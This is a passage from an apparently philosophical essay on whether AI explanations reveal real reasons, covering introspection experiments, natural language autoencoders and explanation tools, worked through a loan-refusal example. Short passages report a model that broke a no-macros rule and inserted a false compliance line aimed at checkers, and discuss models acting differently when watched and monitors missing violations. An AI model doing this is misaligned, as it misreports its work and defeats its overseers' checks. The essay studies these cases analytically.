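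When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it would justify the answer, but the model hadn't used it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to *explain* arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to *do* arithmetic internally without such examples. The two abilities could therefore develop separately.

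Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 shows no self-awareness by Nisbett and Wilson's standard, because an observer's guess would have been just as good. Anyone asked how a stranger had added the two numbers would probably have described carrying the 1.

### Preferences that training put there

*Self-Interpretability* (2025) provides evidence that models can report more about themselves than this. Researchers trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose between options such as flats, loans and holidays according to randomly chosen weights. For example, a model might learn to give natural light three times as much weight as quiet surroundings. The models reported these weights accurately when asked how much each attribute mattered to them. Further training made their reports more accurate, including reports about choices for which the researchers hadn't trained in any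 preferences.

The random weights are this design's best feature, because an observer who knew only what people generally want in a flat couldn't have guessed them. The models therefore weren't just repeating common knowledge. But a model may still have learned its weights as an outsider would, by imagining a few pairs of flats, noticing which it would choose, and inferring the weights from those choices. A comparison with observers, like the one Morris and colleagues made for rental homes, would help test this. A second model would see all the first model's choices and estimate the weights. If the first model's reports were more accurate, it would have information that its choices didn't reveal.

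Training could also have taught the model the preference and the report separately, so that it learned to write "natural light matters most to me" without detecting that preference in itself. The improvement on other choices makes this less likely. But where nobody has assigned random weights, a model's preferences may be fairly ordinary, and training might just have made it better at guessing ordinary preferences.

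### Injected concepts

Experiments with *concept injection* avoid most of this problem. Researchers find the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept such as "bread". They add the pattern to the model's activity while it handles an unrelated prompt, and ask whether it notices an injected thought and what the thought is about. The prompt doesn't mention bread, so an outsider who read the conversation would have no evidence of which concept was injected.

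A model that always claimed to notice something would detect every injection, so the researchers also ask the question when they have injected nothing. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) defines the rates as follows:

- detection rate = P(reports something unusual | injection)
- false-alarm rate = P(reports something unusual | no injection)
- introspection rate = P(reports something unusual and names the concept | injection)

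The paper credits a model with introspective awareness only if its detection rate is higher than its false-alarm rate. The researchers tried 500 concepts, and the model detected 242 of them at least 32% of the time.

In Anthropic's own tests, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the released versions of Claude gave essentially no false alarms, and Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 had the highest success rates. Models without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant gave many false alarms, and none scored above zero overall once these were subtracted from its success rate.

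A model's denial that something influenced it can be weak evidence too, because its answer depends heavily on how researchers ask. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default, the model denied that anything had happened, although its internal activity contained clear signs of the injection, which faded in the last few layers. When the researchers first gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

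Models are worse at identifying the concept than at noticing it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used nine concepts, and with the document, the model's answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which one they had injected, compared with 0.61 without it. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would carry log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that a Qwen and a Llama model often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, frequently guessing apples. Neither gave a false alarm, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, but these samples are small. A model with a 9% false-alarm rate would have about a 6% chance of giving none in 30 trials. Noticing something odd and then giving a plausible but wrong account of it looks much like human confabulation.

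The injection tests are the best evidence here that models can report on their internal states without inferring them from the conversation. But an injection is an artificial disturbance, and a model that can notice one may still not know why it made an ordinary choice.

### Predicting what the model will do

If a model's explanation names the factor that moved it, the explanation should help us predict what the model will do when that factor changes. Researchers can test this by showing a question and the model's answer to a predictor, either a person or another model. The predictor then guesses how the model would answer a variation of the question. If the guesses are more accurate when the predictor also sees the explanation, the explanation contains useful information about the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that models' explanations do make these guesses more accurate.

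Such a result doesn't show that the model has special access to its own workings. Suppose the lender's model rejects an applicant and cites her debts, and the predictor has to guess what would happen if she had half as much debt. The explanation may help by reminding the predictor of a general fact about lending, that debt matters to lenders. A stricter test would compare the model's explanation with one that a different model wrote after seeing the same question and answer. It should also include cases where the real cause is surprising, such as an applicant whose postcode lowered her score.

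Looking inside a model doesn't necessarily make its behaviour easier to predict. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) cites a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods of reading a model's internal activity were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

### Turning internal states into text

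One method in that study was the *natural language autoencoder*, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026. It translates the model's internal state into English rather than relying on the model's own account.

When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an *activation*. The autoencoder takes the activation from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, and gives it to a *verbalizer*. The verbalizer is a copy of the model that receives the activation in place of a word and writes a few short passages describing it. Another copy, the *reconstructor*, sees only this description and tries to recover the original list of numbers. Training adjusts both copies to bring the recovered list closer to the original. The researchers measure success by

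share recovered = 1 − (error of the reconstruction ÷ error of always guessing the average activation).

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the share recovered is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This procedure doesn't require the description to be readable, and in some early runs the description degenerated into garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries of ordinary passages. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries when asked to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. The verbalizer's descriptions may sound like reports of thoughts partly because the verbalizer began by imitating another model's guesses about thoughts.

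The method has still led to discoveries that the researchers could confirm in other ways. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker well before it replied, so the team looked for and found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language.

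### How to check the descriptions

Some claims in a description are about the text the model was reading, so we can check them against it. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, claims about general topics were right about 64% of the time, and claims about specific quotations or numbers only 24% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes, and put more trust in claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, which were more often true. But they established this for claims about the text, and it may not hold for claims about what the model intends or suspects, which we can't check in the same way.

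A good reconstruction is also weaker evidence than it seems that a description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that it shows only that the description contains enough information to pick out the right activation. A host can point out a guest as "the doctor by the window" and everyone will look at the right woman, even if she is a vet. Similarly, the reconstructor may learn which activation goes with a false description. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that training doesn't penalise a false addition to the description if the reconstruction is unchanged.

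*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this by having a model choose between the true account of an activation and an alternative. When the alternative described some other activation, the model chose the true account in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent version of the same account with one, two or four claims made false, the model chose the true account only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. So we can reliably match a description to its state and still get little help from it in deciding whether a particular claim about that state is true.

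Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average. They also found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. But Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details became more common. Chen worked with Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, not Claude, which may account for the difference. Chen slowed the growth in unsupported details by training the verbalizer to describe the whole range of activations that would fit its description, rather than a single one.

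The best check is to change the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 tends to finish the couplet with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description and changed related words similarly. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activity. In about half of the attempts, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house".

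The edit contained the word "mouse", so it might only have made the model more likely to say that word. The team avoided this problem when they returned to the model that gave even numbers for a reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and the model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit didn't mention any number to choose. They conclude that the description captured the model's belief about what would earn a reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the model might have responded the same way to a note in its prompt that even numbers carry a penalty. On their reading, the experiment shows that the state affects the choice, but not that it is a belief. That seems fair, though an effect on the choice is most of what we need if we only want to know what moved the model.

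Bazzani and Mossing gave the method a harder test, based on the hint experiment. They showed Qwen3-8B thirty questions with a black square beside the correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square to see whether it had caused the error. Another model then read a description of the activation at the square and judged whether the hint had been responsible. Its judgements improved only early in the autoencoder's training, and design changes that helped on most other tests didn't help on this one. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. If so, we couldn't always tell why a model answered as it did, even from a perfect description of its state.

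### Omission, confabulation and deceit

An explanation that doesn't name what influenced a model's answer may be an omission, a confabulation or a lie, and each takes different evidence to identify. In an omission, what the model writes may be true but incomplete. This is probably the case for some of Zaman and Srivastava's chains of thought that don't mention the influence, since the written steps did affect the answer.

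Claude's claim that it carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59 is the clearest example of *confabulation*, which has to be sincere as well as false. We can't ask whether a model is sincere in quite the way we ask about a person, but we can ask whether anything in it represents the account as false, and here there is no sign of that. Anthropic also gave Claude a hard mathematics problem with a wrong hint, and found that it worked backwards from the hinted answer to steps that would lead there. This case is harder to classify because, although the steps weren't how Claude reached the answer, it might still have treated them as a fair argument, as people do when they look for reasons to believe what they want to believe.

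*Deceit* also requires the model to represent what it writes as false, or at least misleading, and to write it in order to make someone believe it. The strongest candidate involves Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. Its instructions for a task forbade macros, but it used one and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its code. Its written reasoning didn't mention anyone checking the work, but The Decoder quotes autoencoder descriptions in which the line is called a "compliance marker to signal to potential checkers". The line was false regardless, but the claim that the model *aimed* to mislead a checker comes from those descriptions, and we have the most trouble verifying that sort of claim. It would help to vary whether the model has any reason to expect a checker, much as Shkolnikov varied what the manager knew in his story about insider trading. If the false line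 disappeared when nobody was going to read the code, deceit would be a much better explanation.

References to deception in a description aren't enough to show that the model planned to mislead anyone. In another test, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a calculation tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. The team concluded only that the model had registered the mismatch. A separate analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied mainly on that result.

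Any of the three failures can give someone overseeing a model a plausible account that reassures her when she should look further. Exame reports that in a simulation by Britain's AI Security Institute, a model reviewing another model's actions missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full written reasoning.

The lender's letter that mentions the applicant's debts but not her postcode could be incomplete, confabulated or deceitful. If the debts also lowered her score, the letter may only be incomplete. If they made no difference and the model that wrote the letter had no information about how the score was produced, it confabulated. To look for deceit, the lender could have the model explain the same refusal to an internal auditor. If the postcode appears only in the auditor's version, the model had the information and left it out of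 the applicant's letter. The lender should still check its instructions before blaming the model, since it may have told the model not to discuss postcodes with customers.

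## Do explanation tools reveal a system's reasons?

The lender can calculate an explanation from the scoring program itself instead of relying on what a language model writes about a refusal. Researchers have built many tools for this. *Feature attribution* divides an output among the inputs according to how much each contributed. A *counterfactual explanation* identifies a change in the input that would have changed the decision. Both are easiest to follow with a model simple enough to work out by hand.

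### Two explanations of one refusal

Suppose the lender uses this formula, with income and debt in tens of thousands of pounds:

score = 10 × income − 5 × debt + 15 if the postcode is favoured

It approves anyone who scores at least 30. The applicant earns £30,000, owes £20,000 and lives in a postcode that isn't favoured, so she scores 30 − 10 + 0 = 20.

To attribute this score to her income, debt and postcode, we need something to compare it with. The lender's average applicant earns £40,000 and owes £10,000, and 60% of applicants live in favoured postcodes. The average score is therefore 40 − 5 + (0.6 × 15) = 44. Her score differs from this by 24 points, which we can divide among the three factors.

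| | Applicant's points | Average points | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 40 | −10 |
| Debt | −10 | −5 | −5 |
| Postcode | 0 | 9 | −9 |
| Total | 20 | 44 | −24 |

To give a counterfactual explanation, we change one input at a time. She would have scored 30 with an income of £40,000, 30 with no debt, and 35 with a favoured postcode. Any one of these changes would have been enough for approval.

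Income has the largest attribution, but a different postcode would have added more points than either of the other changes. These results don't conflict, because the attribution compares her with the average applicant, who gets 9 of the 15 points for postcode, while the counterfactual compares her with herself at another address. If 90% of the lender's applicants lived in favoured postcodes, her postcode attribution would be −13.5, the largest of the three. Her file and the formula would be the same, and the same three changes would still get her the loan.

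The difference matters more for a second applicant, who earns £20,000, owes £30,000, lives in an unfavoured postcode and scores 5. Her postcode lowered her score, and its attribution is again −9, but the lender would have refused her even with a favoured postcode, because she would have scored only 20. Clearing her debts would also have raised her score only to 20. The only single change that would have got her the loan is an income of at least £45,000.

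*Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (2021) argues that different kinds of AI explanation don't reduce to one another, and that we should judge each by how well it supports its intended interventions. Someone who wants to reapply next year needs a counterfactual. An auditor who suspects the lender marks down a whole district would learn more from the attributions in thousands of files. Counterfactuals need care because they change one input and leave the others alone. If the first applicant borrowed another £12,000 to move to a favoured postcode, she would score 30 − 16 + 15 = 29, and the lender would refuse her again.

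Neither method shows whether postcode *ought* to count. The attribution would be −9 whether postcodes were a fair guide to flood risk or the lender had chosen them to keep out an ethnic group. To decide whether the postcode is a normative reason for refusing her, we need to know what it has to do with repayment and whether it is fair to hold it against her, and the formula contains neither fact.

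The lender can also choose which true explanation to send. It could tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of £40,000, and not mention her postcode. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023) reports a talk in which Ulrike Luxburg distinguished cooperative settings, where everyone wants the most accurate explanation, from adversarial ones. A company that refuses a loan has little motive to give the actual reason, because the applicant might use it to make the smallest change that gets her approved. The lender has this choice however good the tools are, though laws on credit refusals may limit it.

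### When the tool only approximates the model

We could read these explanations off the formula because it was short and we could see it. If the lender uses an opaque model with millions of weights, a tool has to estimate how the inputs affect the output, often by varying them and recording the results.

LIME, one of the best-known tools, builds a simple substitute for the model around one person's case. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) describe how LIME takes an applicant the model has refused and constructs a linear formula that would refuse him too. It then reports the formula's weights as the explanation. Another applicant would get different weights, because a straight line can follow a curve closely at one point but not everywhere.

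Suppose that the lender's real model subtracts 2.5 × debt² instead of 5 × debt. The first applicant's debt of 2 still takes 10 points off her score, which remains 20. A straight line that touches the curve at her level of debt has a slope of 10 points for every £10,000. The tool's explanation therefore implies that owing £10,000 less would raise her score to 30. She pays off £10,000 and reapplies. Her remaining debt takes off 2.5 points, so she scores 27.5 and the lender refuses her again. Someone who owed £10,000 from the start would have got an explanation with half that slope.

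SHAP, another leading tool, estimates *Shapley values*, which come from cooperative game theory. Babic and his co-authors illustrate them with a shared taxi. If Alice orders the taxi, it costs $10, and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob orders it, it costs $15, and adding Alice costs another $5. Alice adds either $10 or $5, depending on who orders, and her Shapley value is the average, $7.50. Bob's is $12.50.

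We need this kind of averaging when a model's inputs interact. Suppose a model gives 20 points to people who have both a high income and a favoured postcode, but none to people with only one. An applicant with neither is 20 points behind someone with both. Whichever input we take away first accounts for all 20 points, and taking away the other then makes no difference. Averaging the two orders gives −10 for each input. This is a sensible way to share out the difference, but nothing in the model corresponds to the even split. Exact Shapley values also require the model's output for every combination of inputs. The number of combinations grows from 8 for three inputs to more than a million for 20, so SHAP estimates the values.

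Babic and colleagues conclude that such tools rationalise a decision after the fact and can't supply a motivating reason, and they would rather ask whether the decision was justified. But an approximation can still identify the right factor. In the example with the curve, debt did lower the applicant's score, and the tool was wrong only about how much a smaller debt would help. We could calculate the explanation when the formula was visible, but for an opaque model it is a hypothesis, which we can test by giving the model the altered file. If the lender had done this before writing to her, it would have found that paying off £10,000 wasn't enough.

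### Explanations in terms of beliefs and goals

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) discusses programs that learn from labelled examples to predict, for example, whether a prisoner will reoffend. He thinks approximate explanations are often good enough for someone who wants to judge whether a decision was justified. An explanation often suffices, he holds, if it has roughly the structure of beliefs and goals and lets us predict the system's behaviour much better than chance. He bases this on Dennett's intentional stance.

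Zerilli argues, in part, that we ask no more of people. When a council bans tall buildings, we ask which two or three considerations influenced most of the councillors, not what happened in their brains. They might tell us that they wanted to protect a park. When a machine takes over a person's job and its workings are about as hard to inspect as a person's, he thinks we should start from the same standard and depart from it only for a special reason.

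One of Zerilli's examples is a neural network that takes in 80 facts about a prisoner and assigns a risk of reoffending. We can treat those facts as its beliefs about the prisoner, and what it learned in training as further beliefs, such as that people over 21 whose offence was above level 8 in seriousness are high-risk. Its goal is to assign a risk score, which Zerilli admits is rather trivial. He claims only that something plays the part in interpreting the network that beliefs play in interpreting a person, not that the network literally has beliefs. Zerilli thinks that a few such beliefs may be enough to predict a system's scores, and cites Dressel and Farid's study of an American risk tool that used 137 variables. They found that a person's age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as accurately as the tool did. But this doesn't show that those two facts would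 predict the tool's scores, because two methods can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about many individual people.

Requiring an explanation to predict behaviour rules out some bad explanations. If the lender's letter gives only the applicant's debts as the reason, a reader will expect the lender to refuse someone with the same income and debts who lives across the river. Under the original formula, that person would score 35 and get the loan. So the letter fails Zerilli's test, even if it sounds reasonable.

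But an explanation can pass the test and still cite the wrong factor. Zerilli discusses a model that uses criminal history and age but has no information about race. If race is correlated with both, an explanation that cites race may predict the model's scores well. He calls such an explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable, because it brings out the correlation. That seems right for someone checking for discrimination. But the model can't have acted on race, because race was not one of its inputs. So an explanation can predict a system's behaviour without identifying its reason.

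Zerilli's best case for talking about beliefs involves a classifier that told wolves from huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, used it to show that the classifier relied on snow in the background, because the wolves in its training pictures were usually standing in snow. Zerilli restates this as the belief that snow indicates a wolf. We can see that this belief is a bad reason for calling an animal a wolf, but we could see the problem just as well from the statement that the output depended on the snow. Zerilli accepts that an explanation without beliefs and goals would do, provided it was brief and predicted well. This makes his defence of the tools more convincing, but it also means the defence doesn't depend on the tools revealing a system's motivating reasons.

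He also admits that we may know what a system relied on and still not know how to interpret it. One medical system associated asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because doctors treated patients with asthma more aggressively. Nobody could have learned this from an attribution that gave asthma a favourable number, and a hospital that took the number at face value might have sent those patients home.

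### Graff's objection

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues against Zerilli that these tools don't provide reason explanations. He also addresses Baum and colleagues' proposal, in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, that systems should give reason explanations to the people who supervise them, for example in hiring. Graff divides accounts of reason explanations into two families and argues that neither fits these tools.

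In the first family of accounts, a motivating reason consists in the agent's causal or dispositional states. Davidson's account, on which the officer's desire and belief cause the refusal, is the familiar example. Graff points out that motivating reasons characteristically involve a normative attitude. The loan officer, for example, reacts to the postcode and also takes it to count against lending. Graff says it is unclear how the states of an opaque model could ground such an attitude. Singh, in *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons*, goes further and makes this attitude part of what a motivating reason is.

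Someone might object that the formula has this attitude too, because adding 15 points for a favoured postcode is a way of treating the postcode as counting in favour. If a normative attitude is only a disposition to respond in this way, the formula has one, and so does a thermostat that responds to cold. Graff therefore needs a stricter requirement, perhaps that the officer could ask himself whether the district deserves his distrust. But the requirement can't be too strict, since a small child can act for a reason without ever questioning it. Deciding where to draw the line is the hardest problem for this half of his argument, though a formula with three inputs falls short on almost any view.

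In the second family, a reason explanation makes sense of a decision by interpreting it. Graff says it should show the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective. Whoever gives the explanation should be able to answer further questions accurately about why the decision seemed good. Suppose we ask the officer what he has against the district, and he says three borrowers there defaulted in his first year. If we ask why that matters, he says he wants the bank to get its money back. We may think he is concluding far too much from three borrowers, but we can recognise the concern.

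We can't ask questions like these about an attribution of −9. An engineer could add that past borrowers from the district repaid less often, and that training therefore gave favoured postcodes a positive weight. This explains how the weight got there, but it doesn't show that the formula has a concern that the weight serves. An officer who cared about repayment would take an interest if the applicant's wealthy aunt guaranteed the loan, but the formula has no input for a guarantee. Saying that the formula "wants" the lender to get its money back would predict its scores no better than doing the arithmetic, so it doesn't qualify by Dennett's standard either.

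Graff concludes that we should think of the tools as giving causal or other kinds of explanation, and warns that people who expect them to give a system's reasons may rely on the system too much. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, doubts even that the explanations are causal, because he thinks machine-learning systems are best understood as mathematical objects. Nothing causes 30 − 10 to be less than 30, since that is a fact of arithmetic. But the refusal was an event, and it happened because a computer applied the formula to her file. We can call the explanation mathematical when it is about the formula and causal when it is about the refusal, but it doesn't give a motivating reason in either case.

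### The objection applied to language models

Graff's argument concerns opaque classification models and the tools that explain them. The officer's answers showed what those models lack, but a language model can produce similar answers. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model that processes each applicant's whole file and outputs a decision. If we ask why the applicant's debts counted against her, its answer may be that she would have too little left each month to pay the instalments. If we ask why that matters, its answer may include her hardship and the lender's losses.

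Graff also requires the answers to be accurate. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, denies that a language model's account of its own output is an explanation, because it isn't accurate. The experiments on hints partly support him, since models often left out an influence that had changed their answer. But models trained to have random preferences could report those preferences quite well. So the accuracy of a language model's answers depends on the model and the question, and researchers can investigate it. The three-input formula, by contrast, has no perspective for an answer to describe, accurately or not.

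We can also test whether a language model has a recognisable concern. Suppose it says that it refused the applicant to spare her hardship. We add to her file a letter from her aunt, who promises to repay the lender if the applicant defaults but will then recover the full amount from her. This protects the lender and does little for the applicant. A model concerned about her hardship should still refuse her, while one concerned about the lender's losses should be more willing to approve. We could then remove the letter and add that the applicant's rent is about to fall by £300 a month, which ought to matter under either concern. If one concern predicted the model's decisions across many such changes, including ones nobody had tried before, we would have a good reason to ascribe it to the model. A list of weights on the original inputs could not predict the effect of the aunt's letter, since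 the letter wasn't one of those inputs.

That would largely meet Graff's second set of conditions, but the concern might belong to a role the model is playing. If the lender's instructions tell the model to act as a cautious loan officer, it can explain its decisions from that officer's point of view, just as a novelist can explain why a character refused a loan. In Shkolnikov's experiments, a model told to maximise returns adopted a ruthless trader's manner more than the trader's aim. The lender should therefore repeat the test with reworded instructions. If the concern disappears when the lender removes the word "cautious", the instructions explain the refusal better than anything the model cares about.

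Graff's point about normative attitudes is harder to answer. Feature attribution can be applied to a language model, but it only assigns numbers to words in the file. It might show that "debt" made the model more likely to refuse without showing whether the model *took* the debt to count against her. Experiments that change a model's internal states come closer to showing this. In Anthropic's experiment with odd and even numbers, editing the model's internal state from "reward" to "penalty" changed which numbers it chose. Evidently, a state about what an answer would earn influenced the model's choice. Such a state is more like an attitude in favour of something than a fixed weight is, although Šekrst and Geld dispute that it amounts to a belief.

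So Graff seems right that a tool can't supply a reason explanation by itself, but his argument is weaker against a tool used with the model's answers. The answers supply possible reasons that people can recognise, and the tool helps test whether those reasons affected the decision.

Language models also cause a problem for Zerilli, who assumes that the systems he discusses are too simple to have deceptive motives and so takes their good faith for granted. That is reasonable for a network that only produces a risk score. But a language model might give one account when it expects someone to check its work and behave differently when it doesn't. An explanation could then predict the model's decisions throughout a test but not afterwards.

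### Neurons as reasons

Feature attribution works with a network's inputs. In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) look instead at its neurons, units that each produce a number, called an activation, every time the network processes an input. They treat each neuron as a reason for or against various propositions.

They start with a set of situations in which someone could use the network. A neuron's *reasons vector* is the list of its activations in those situations. To work out what the neuron supports, they start with a probability for each situation, multiply it by e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the neuron's activation there, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The strength with which the neuron supports a proposition A is

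strength = ½ log [(odds of A afterwards) ÷ (odds of A before)],

where the odds of A are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. A positive strength means that the neuron supports A, and a negative one means that it counts against A.

Suppose there are four past applicants, each with a starting probability of 0.25, and one neuron in the lender's network has these activations:

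| Applicant | Repaid? | Favoured postcode? | Activation | e to that power | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 2 | 7.39 | 0.534 |
| 2 | Yes | No | 1 | 2.72 | 0.197 |
| 3 | No | Yes | 1 | 2.72 | 0.197 |
| 4 | No | No | 0 | 1.00 | 0.072 |

The probability that the applicant repaid has risen from 0.5 (odds of 1) to 0.534 + 0.197 = 0.731 (odds of about 2.72). The neuron therefore supports "this applicant repaid" with a strength of ½ log 2.72 = 0.5. But it supports "this applicant lives in a favoured postcode" just as strongly, because applicants 1 and 3 also have a combined probability of 0.731. Hornischer and Leitgeb see an advantage in letting one neuron support several propositions, since neurons in real networks often respond to several things. They interpret a group of neurons by adding their reasons vectors.

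This shows only what we could learn from the neuron's activity. To find out whether the network uses that information, Hornischer and Leitgeb changed the activations. Their first network recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy. For images of a given digit, they took the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against that digit, and set each to its average activation minus three times its current one. If a neuron averaged 1 and was currently at −2, they set it to 7. For every digit except 1, the network then always gave a different answer. Making the network give a particular wrong answer was harder. They changed the 20 neurons that most strongly supported the digit they wanted, and this worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits.

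They also tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. They used one set of sentences to find which positions in the model's internal activity supported each verdict, and a different set of 500 for the test. The unmodified model was right 91.2% of the time. They then changed ten positions in its last layer, reversing the five that most strongly supported its verdict and setting the five that counted most strongly against it to their averages. This flipped 97.9% of the correct "positive" verdicts and 98.6% of the correct "negative" ones.

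These changes were large, and a large enough change might disrupt any network. But if they had only broken the language model, it would be surprising for it to give the opposite verdict so reliably in both directions. Comparing them with equally large changes to randomly chosen positions would help settle this. A more serious limitation is that the changes were made at the last layer. The model may already have reached its verdict by then, so the changes may have altered what it was about to write without affecting its grounds for writing it.

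The team also used the method to train the digit network, giving its output neurons stronger reasons for the right digits. This made the network more accurate on images altered to fool it. At one level of alteration, it got 78.6% right, compared with 69.9% for a network without this training.

It is less clear that the neurons are reasons in the motivating sense. Hornischer and Leitgeb discuss epistemic reasons, which are reasons for belief, and describe having one as an attitude that raises the probability an agent gives to a proposition. But the calculation doesn't establish that the network has any attitudes. A falling barometer raises the probability of rain for anyone who reads it, and we can calculate a reasons vector for it from a description of four days of weather, but the barometer itself has no reason to believe that it will rain. Unlike the barometer, the neurons affect a further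 decision, and the evidence for this comes from the interventions, not from the definition of strength.

The strength also measures only how much a reason supports a conclusion, and leaves out the reason's content. "Her debts leave her £200 a month" supports the conclusion that the applicant won't repay, but its content is about her debts and income. Hornischer and Leitgeb do offer a way to find the content. They say that a neuron represents the set of situations in which its activation is positive. In the example these are applicants 1, 2 and 3, so the neuron would represent "repaid or lives in a favoured postcode". It is hard to imagine anyone refusing or approving a loan on that ground, and with a larger set of applicants the neuron might represent something else.

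The method is therefore better described as finding evidence the network uses. That is more than a correlation, and on an account like Dretske's it could be enough for a reason, if the neuron came to have its effect through learning and because of what it indicates. On Davidson's or Graff's account, the attitude would still be missing. In the lender's case, raising the neuron's activation might lead to more approvals whether the neuron tracked likely repayment or the postcode, so this intervention couldn't show which one the network was acting on. The lender would also have to change only the postcode in an applicant's file and see whether the neuron's activation changed.

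## Must a decision's reasons be open to inspection?

An experienced loan officer reads a file and feels that something is wrong with it. The suspiciously round income figures bother him, but he doesn't realize this, so he has a reason for refusing the applicant that he can't state. Another officer knows that he refuses people because of their postcode and keeps this to himself, but the lender finds out by estimating from his past decisions how much weight he gives each factor.

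Someone can have a reason without being able to state it, and other people can sometimes check a reason that nobody has stated. The postcode was the second officer's reason even while no one else knew about it, so a reason doesn't have to be open to inspection. Whether people who make decisions, or who leave them to machines, ought to let others inspect their reasons is a moral and political question. The answer may depend on whether the person asking has to act on a system's advice, is affected by its decision, or is a citizen who wants to know how organisations use their power.

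### An employee who disagrees with the system

Baum and colleagues, who want systems to give reasons to the people supervising them, describe a personnel manager called Herbert. He has read the applications for an important post and put April, a Black woman, in his top three. She has relevant experience and excellent grades from Yale, speaks a foreign language and has worked abroad. The company's hiring system leaves her out of its top three and doesn't explain why. A trustworthy watchdog has accredited the system, but Herbert knows that accredited systems can have hidden faults.

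The system may be marking April down for her race and sex, or it may have picked up something Herbert missed, such as that people with her combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so he can't weigh the system's grounds against his own, and whatever he decides will be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues hold that people are directly responsible for an act only under descriptions they were in a position to know. Someone who turns on a light and, through a freak fault, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Similarly, if Herbert follows a biased system, he is responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her. April then has nobody to blame, and managers like Herbert have less incentive to be careful.

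They propose that the system report the considerations it relied on, their weights, and how they affect one another. A counterfactual might not be enough. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her, and an explanation tool reports that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. The bribe might only cancel the credit April gets for her degree, or it might also count against her as a sign of dishonesty. Herbert might accept the first and reject the second, but he can't tell from the counterfactual which one the system relied on.

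However, Herbert could decide sensibly without knowing the system's grounds if he knew how often it was right when they disagreed. If it had been right in 80 of their last 100 disagreements, following it wouldn't be arbitrary. An explanation could make him worse at catching the system's mistakes. Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, cites a study in which simple, transparent models made people less able to notice and correct serious errors. In another study, any explanation made healthcare providers more likely to follow inaccurate recommendations. An explanation might therefore make Herbert more confident without making him better informed, and leave him to blame for an error he had little chance of spotting.

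This is a serious objection, but 80 out of 100 is an average, and April may not be an average case. If bias caused most of the 20 errors, then Herbert should overrule the system for applicants like her. He needs to know what kinds of mistakes it makes, and he could learn this from tests that vary applicants' race and sex as well as from an explanation of April's result. Baum and colleagues can accept this, since they claim only that explanations are one good way to make sure that someone is responsible. They also accept that a fully automated system may sometimes be better, as when there is no time for a self-driving car to give an explanation.

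### Finding one's way through an institution

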